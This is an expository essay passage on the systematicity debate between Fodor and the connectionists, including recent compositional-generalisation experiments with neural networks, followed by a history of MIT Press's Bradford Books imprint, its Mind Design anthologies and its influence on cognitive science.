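Fodor's main reply to connectionism didn't depend on verbs. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued from systematicity, the fact that whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of how minds are built must explain it.
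3. Inner symbols explain it. Someone who can combine symbols for John, Mary and loving into one of these thoughts has everything needed for the other.
4. A network without such symbols doesn't explain it, because an engineer could just as well build one that had the first thought and lacked the second.
5. A network with such symbols does explain it, but then it merely implements a symbol system.
6. So connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or is no alternative to the language of thought.

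Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't deny that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, make the point with a language of only four sentences, which relate *a* and *b* to themselves and to each other. A speaker could use this language with only a list of the four sentences. But if every speaker had exactly those four, the list wouldn't explain why nobody had just three.

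Step 3 is open to a similar complaint. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Kenneth Aizawa's objection that a machine can compute with symbols for John, Mary and loving without being systematic. For instance, its program might never put Mary first. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a program would need an extra rule to block sentences that put Mary first. That is true, but it leaves only a difference of degree, because it shows only that systematicity is easier to achieve in a symbol system than in a network.

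Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, accepted that networks had to explain systematicity and proposed a way for them to do it. Suppose John is the pattern (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1). The role of lover is (1, 1), and the role of loved one is (1, −1). To put a person in a role, multiply each of the person's numbers by each of the role's numbers:

- John as lover: (1, 1, 2, 2)
- Mary as loved one: (3, −3, 1, −1)
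- The sum, "John loves Mary": (4, −2, 3, 1)

Swapping the roles gives (4, 2, 3, −1) for "Mary loves John". Like a taste, each thought is a point given by four numbers, and no single number stands for John. But we can find the lover in the first thought by adding each pair of numbers and halving the result. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the two numbers that represent John.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a sentence contains its words, whereas only the total pattern exists in Smolensky's network, so the parts can't cause anything. Their objection seems too strict, because weighted connections can add and halve, so a later unit could respond to who the lover is. A better objection is that Smolensky chose the scheme himself, so he showed that a network can have structured thoughts but not why a brain would come to have them.

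### What trained networks can combine

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that training could supply the missing structure. They trained a small network on 100,000 puzzles in invented languages, each with its own rules. For example, if "dax" means a red disc, "kiki" a blue one and "dax blicket" three red ones, then "kiki blicket" should mean three blue ones. They then gave the network new puzzles with its connections fixed. It answered correctly about four times in five, much as people did, and Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

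Others soon found gaps. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, point out that 179 of the 200 validation puzzles combined operations in ways already present in the training set. Even so, the network got only 41% of the questions right on its worst test puzzle. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 100 new strings in the grammar that Lake and Baroni used for their main test. The network always got 51 of them right and always got 25 wrong, however the words and colours were paired. It had trained on rules that produce two to eight discs, and it couldn't learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on the new strings, but it's hard to imagine an adult who understands "repeat eight times" but not "repeat nine times".

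The evidence for large language models is better. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that these models don't show the piecemeal understanding that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected, such as grasping "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data.

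In experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, took familiar procedures apart and reused the pieces. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers trained models only on chains of three functions, each applied to the result of the one before, then tested them on single functions and on unseen chains of two to eight. Models that had only imitated worked examples did much worse as the chains grew longer. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unseen chains by 40.3% on average but helped far less on chains the models had already seen, which wouldn't happen if the models had merely memorised whole chains.

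A network working alone still has trouble with tasks much longer than those it trained on. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, put a language model inside a program that stores a long text and lets the model write code to split the text and send the pieces to other copies of the model. After training only on short tasks, the combination handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In one case, it trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and was tested on texts of two to four million. The bare network often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Fodor could fairly say that the best results on long tasks came from adding an explicit symbol system. But the network wrote the code, and people also use pencil and paper for long sums.

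In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) found a sharper difference between people and models. They taught both an invented verb, "blorked", using active sentences in which white things blorked red things, a pattern no English verb follows. People were about as accurate with the passive, as in "has been blorked by", as with the active, but every model did worse. Some models succeeded when the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, so that the new verb resembled "drink". These models seem to have extended the verb by analogy with familiar ones, whereas people could rely on grammatical form alone. The largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

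### What this means for Fodor and the Churchlands

The experiments refute a claim often attributed to Fodor, that a network can't combine ideas freely unless an engineer builds symbols into it. They also suggest an answer to the question he and Pylyshyn did ask. A language model learns from text by people whose language is systematic, and it will predict that text better if it treats "John" much the same wherever the name occurs. On this account, the model is systematic because of what it learned rather than how it was built. The explanation may not apply to children, though. Griffiths and colleagues put a child's experience at 10 to 100 million words, compared with trillions for a large model. Fodor could reply that children manage with so little because they start with a language of thought.

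Fodor may also have been right that systematic thinking needs thoughts with parts. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that ordinary networks learn to combine the parts of tasks in new ways when they have enough data and units. In the networks that succeed, a task's parts can be recovered from a weighted sum of the inner activity, much as one recovers John from (4, −2, 3, 1). That looks more like Smolensky's patterns than Fodor's strings of symbols.

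The Churchlands were right that patterns of activity and learned connections can do far more than most of their critics expected, including much of what people do with language, but it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role, a pattern of activity could play that role as well as a sentence could. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument would rule this out if nothing a network knows could be separated from the rest, but in Redhardt's networks at least some things can be. Neuroscientists have also yet to produce the replacement for folk psychology that the Churchlands predicted, so someone in Arizona who wants to know when to meet a visitor's flight still has to ask what the visitor intends to do.

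## What the imprint did for the debate, and how that can be measured

A publisher can affect a debate by selling books to students and by printing opponents together, and Bradford Books did both. Fodor and the Churchlands would still have disagreed about beliefs if another press had published their books.

### Paperbacks, textbooks and series

Dennett had bargained for an immediate paperback of *Brainstorms*, but later Bradford books didn't always get one. CiNii Books lists a paperback of Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* from 1983, the year the book came out. But it dates the first MIT Press paperbacks of Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence* to 1989, two and four years after the hardbacks.

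Some of the books were still cheap in the 1990s. In a 1998 review, the computer engineer Varol Akman listed Haugeland's second anthology, *Mind Design II*, at $19.50 in paperback and $40 in cloth. He called it inexpensive for its size and recommended it for graduate courses on AI and philosophy. The paperback of its successor, *Mind Design III* (2023), has an Australian list price of 175 Australian dollars, or about US$115. The earlier paperback's 1997 price would be about $37 in 2023 money. The comparison is rough because books tend to cost more in Australia, but a student can no longer easily afford a paperback at that price.

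Bradford also published textbooks for a subject that had few of them, and a teacher could build a whole course from its list. Paul Churchland's *Matter and Consciousness* (1984) went through three editions, the last in 2013. *An Invitation to Cognitive Science* (1990) covered language, vision and thinking in three volumes. Goldman's *Readings in Philosophy and Cognitive Science* (1993) was an 860-page anthology for philosophy courses. MIT Press's *Mind Readings* (1998) collected essays to go with Paul Thagard's introductory textbook, *Mind*.

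Hilary Putnam and Ned Block edited a series called Representation and Mind. Block, who had helped send Harry Stanton to Dennett, also edited *Imagery* (1981), a Bradford anthology about whether people think in pictures. Their series included Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988), which argued against the functionalism he had helped found. CiNii also lists Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) in the series, which argued that computation, as psychologists understood it, explained only part of the mind. Putnam and Fodor, two of the people most responsible for the comparison between minds and computers, thus set out its limits in the same series. The series was still running in 2012, when it included a book on consciousness by Rocco Gennaro.

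### Three editions of *Mind Design*

The anthologies are the clearest case of a publisher bringing opponents together. Haugeland conceived the first *Mind Design* (1981) as a sequel to Alan Ross Anderson's *Minds and Machines* (1964) and avoided repeating anything in it. He left out Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game, the origin of the Turing test, because Anderson had already reprinted it.

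The contents changed a great deal over the next four decades:

| Edition | Chapters | Kept from the previous edition | Dropped from the previous edition | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | 13 | – | – | 13 |
| 1997 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 2023 | 24 | 7 | 9 | 17 |

The essays in the original collection are mostly about classical AI and whether it could work (MIT Press, 1981). Haugeland kept four of them in the 1997 edition: Newell and Simon on symbols, Searle's Chinese room, Dreyfus's criticism of AI, and a proposal by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky for storing knowledge about typical situations. He dropped essays by Putnam and the philosopher Donald Davidson, which Akman regretted. He also replaced Dennett's "Intentional Systems" with "True Believers", a later essay on the same strategy.

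Seven of the 16 chapters in the 1997 edition were about connectionism, an emphasis Akman thought some readers would find unwarranted. Haugeland arranged them as a debate. Paul Churchland made the case for networks, and Jay Rosenberg replied to him. Next came Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on connectionism, followed by Ramsey, Stich and Garon's claim that networks might show there are no beliefs. Andy Clark then argued against both papers. A student who bought the book could follow the dispute without looking up five publications.

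Two other new chapters questioned whether thinking needs representations or computation. Rodney Brooks described robots that react to what they sense without consulting an inner model of the world. Timothy van Gelder argued that the governor of a steam engine, which continuously adjusts the engine's speed, was a better model for the mind than a computer. Akman hoped that van Gelder's programme would prove barren.

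Haugeland died in 2010, and the philosophers Carl Craver and Colin Klein prepared the third edition, *Mind Design III*. They kept Brooks's chapter but dropped van Gelder's and every connectionist chapter except an introduction by Rumelhart. They added work on deep neural networks, causal reasoning and neuroscience, and put Margaret Boden's reply to Searle straight after his essay.

Only Searle's essay and Newell and Simon's appear in all three editions. Akman had thought Newell and Simon's could easily be dropped, because every modern AI textbook covered its ideas. Searle's inclusion is easier to understand, because improvements in machine performance between 1981 and 2023 couldn't make his objection out of date. By 2023 researchers had largely stopped trying to build common sense out of rules, and Craver and Klein dropped Dreyfus's essay. But they kept the worry about performance in the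 book by including Fodor's chapter on general reasoning from *The Modularity of Mind* and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's essay "Why AI Is Harder than We Think".

An anthology is an imperfect record of a debate, because editors must also consider length, permissions and what suits a course. Craver and Klein left out Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper on systematicity, yet researchers were still testing neural networks against its argument in 2025 and 2026.

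### Counting the books

The Japanese catalogue CiNii Books lists 577 entries under the Bradford label. They divide by date as follows:

| Date of the edition | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| 1981–89 | 72 |
| 1990–2009 | 454 |
| 2010–17 | 51 |

The list has fewer books than entries, because a hardback, a paperback and a reprint can each have their own entry. The 17 oldest entries cover 13 books. If the same ratio held for the whole list, it would cover around 440 books, though 17 entries are a small sample.

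The catalogue also has gaps. Its entries for 1981 don't include *Mind Design*, and some books are missing from the list because cataloguers recorded "A Bradford book" in a note. Not all the books were about the mind. The label was on a textbook of medical ethics in 1983 and on two volumes about the biophysics of cells in 1996.

The label seems to have faded in the 2010s. CiNii Books and its neighbouring pages list 21 entries for 2010, six for 2014 and three for 2015. The latest, from 2017, are a volume on moral psychology and the fortieth-anniversary edition of *Brainstorms*. Some of the decline may reflect what Japanese libraries bought. But a German library's record of Haugeland, Craver and Klein's *Mind Design III* (2023) lists only MIT Press as the publisher and has no Bradford note, so the third edition probably doesn't carry the label, though the first two did.

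Counting notable books is harder than counting entries, because someone has to decide what is notable. MIT Press named 20 titles in the cognitive, behavioural and brain sciences in its anniversary brochure. At least nine of them carried the Bradford label in some edition:

- *Matter and Consciousness*
- *The Modularity of Mind*
- *Elbow Room*, Dennett's book on free will
- *Mind Design II*
- the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*
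- Churchland and Sejnowski's *The Computational Brain* (1992)
- *The Sexual Brain*, by the neuroscientist Simon LeVay
- *The Cognitive Neurosciences*, a large handbook
- Wilson and Keil's *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* (1999), which has 471 entries

This is good evidence that Bradford mattered to MIT Press but weak evidence that it mattered to anyone else, because the Press was choosing from its own books to advertise them.

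The University of Minnesota compiled a more independent ranking through *The Millennium Project* (1999), run by its Center for Cognitive Sciences. Anyone could nominate influential twentieth-century works on the university's website, and a panel then ranked the top 100. The list, which survives in Minnesota State University Moorhead's *The one hundred most influential works in cognitive science*, includes at least three Bradford titles: *Parallel Distributed Processing* (fifth), *The Modularity of Mind* (seventh) and *The Intentional Stance* (sixty-sixth).

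By this measure, Bradford did very well, although it published only three of the 100 works on the list. Most of the works are older than the imprint, and many are journal articles. Only 11 are books from 1981 or later. Bradford published three of those, and so did Harvard University Press, whose highest entry is twenty-seventh. MIT Press published another of the 11, Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

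The panel had its own biases. Only one of its nine members represented philosophy, and one of the neuroscientists, Apostolos Georgopoulos, had co-written two of the winning papers. The ranking also covers all of cognitive science, including memory and vision, so it is only a rough guide to the debate about thinking machines.

### The textbook on reinforcement learning

Bradford's readers could also learn how to build AI systems. For the early 1990s, CiNii Books lists John Koza's *Genetic Programming*, on breeding computer programs by a process like natural selection, and a new edition of John Holland's book on similar methods. Eugene Charniak's *Statistical Language Learning* covered learning language patterns from the statistics of text, which is also how engineers begin training today's language models.

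The most important of these books is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (1998). A program learning chess by reinforcement might receive a reward only when it wins, so it would have to work out which of its earlier moves helped it win. Sutton and Barto explain algorithms for doing this.

Sutton and Barto's textbook became the standard introduction to reinforcement learning, and MIT Press published a second edition in 2018. When the Association for Computing Machinery gave the pair the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, it said the textbook was still the standard reference in the field and had been cited over 75,000 times. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and write programs. By publishing this textbook, Bradford may have done more to help people build capable machines than any of its philosophers did.

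It is unclear how much credit the Bradford editors deserve. Sutton and Barto's book also belonged to an MIT Press series on machine learning, and the Press had employed a separate editor for computer science and AI since at least 1988. The words "A Bradford book" don't show who found the authors or persuaded them to write.

### Would the debate have gone differently without Bradford?

Several of the most important arguments began without Bradford. Thomas Y. Crowell published Fodor's *The Language of Thought* in 1975, and Harper & Row published Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Searle's Chinese room appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1980, a year before *Mind Design* came out, together with more than two dozen commentaries, many of them hostile. All three are on the Minnesota list, and the Chinese room ranks above *The Intentional Stance*.

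Other publishers produced anthologies too. Basic Books published Hofstadter and Dennett's *The Mind's I* (1981), which also reprinted Searle. Boden edited a collection for Oxford University Press in 1990 that shared three essays with the first *Mind Design*. Robert Cummins had published two books with Bradford, but he co-edited *Minds, Brains, and Computers* (1999) for Blackwell. Without Bradford, students in the 1990s would still have had these essays in convenient form.

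The case for Bradford is strongest for its first few years. In 1981 Newell and Simon's essay was in a computing journal and Searle's was in a journal for psychologists and neuroscientists. Few people would have read both regularly. Akman, a computer engineer and so one of the readers he describes, writes that *Mind Design* helped introduce contemporary philosophers of mind to the AI community. This is one person's opinion from 17 years later, but a publisher can put an argument in front of people who wouldn't otherwise come across it.

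Without Bradford, Dennett would probably have found another publisher for *Brainstorms*, but the book might not have come out in paperback at once, and Hofstadter might not have reviewed it if it had been launched with less publicity. Old reading lists would be a better test of the imprint's influence than rankings of famous books. If AI students in the 1980s read Searle and Dreyfus mainly in *Mind Design*, Bradford was responsible for more of the debate than one would infer from where their work first appeared.
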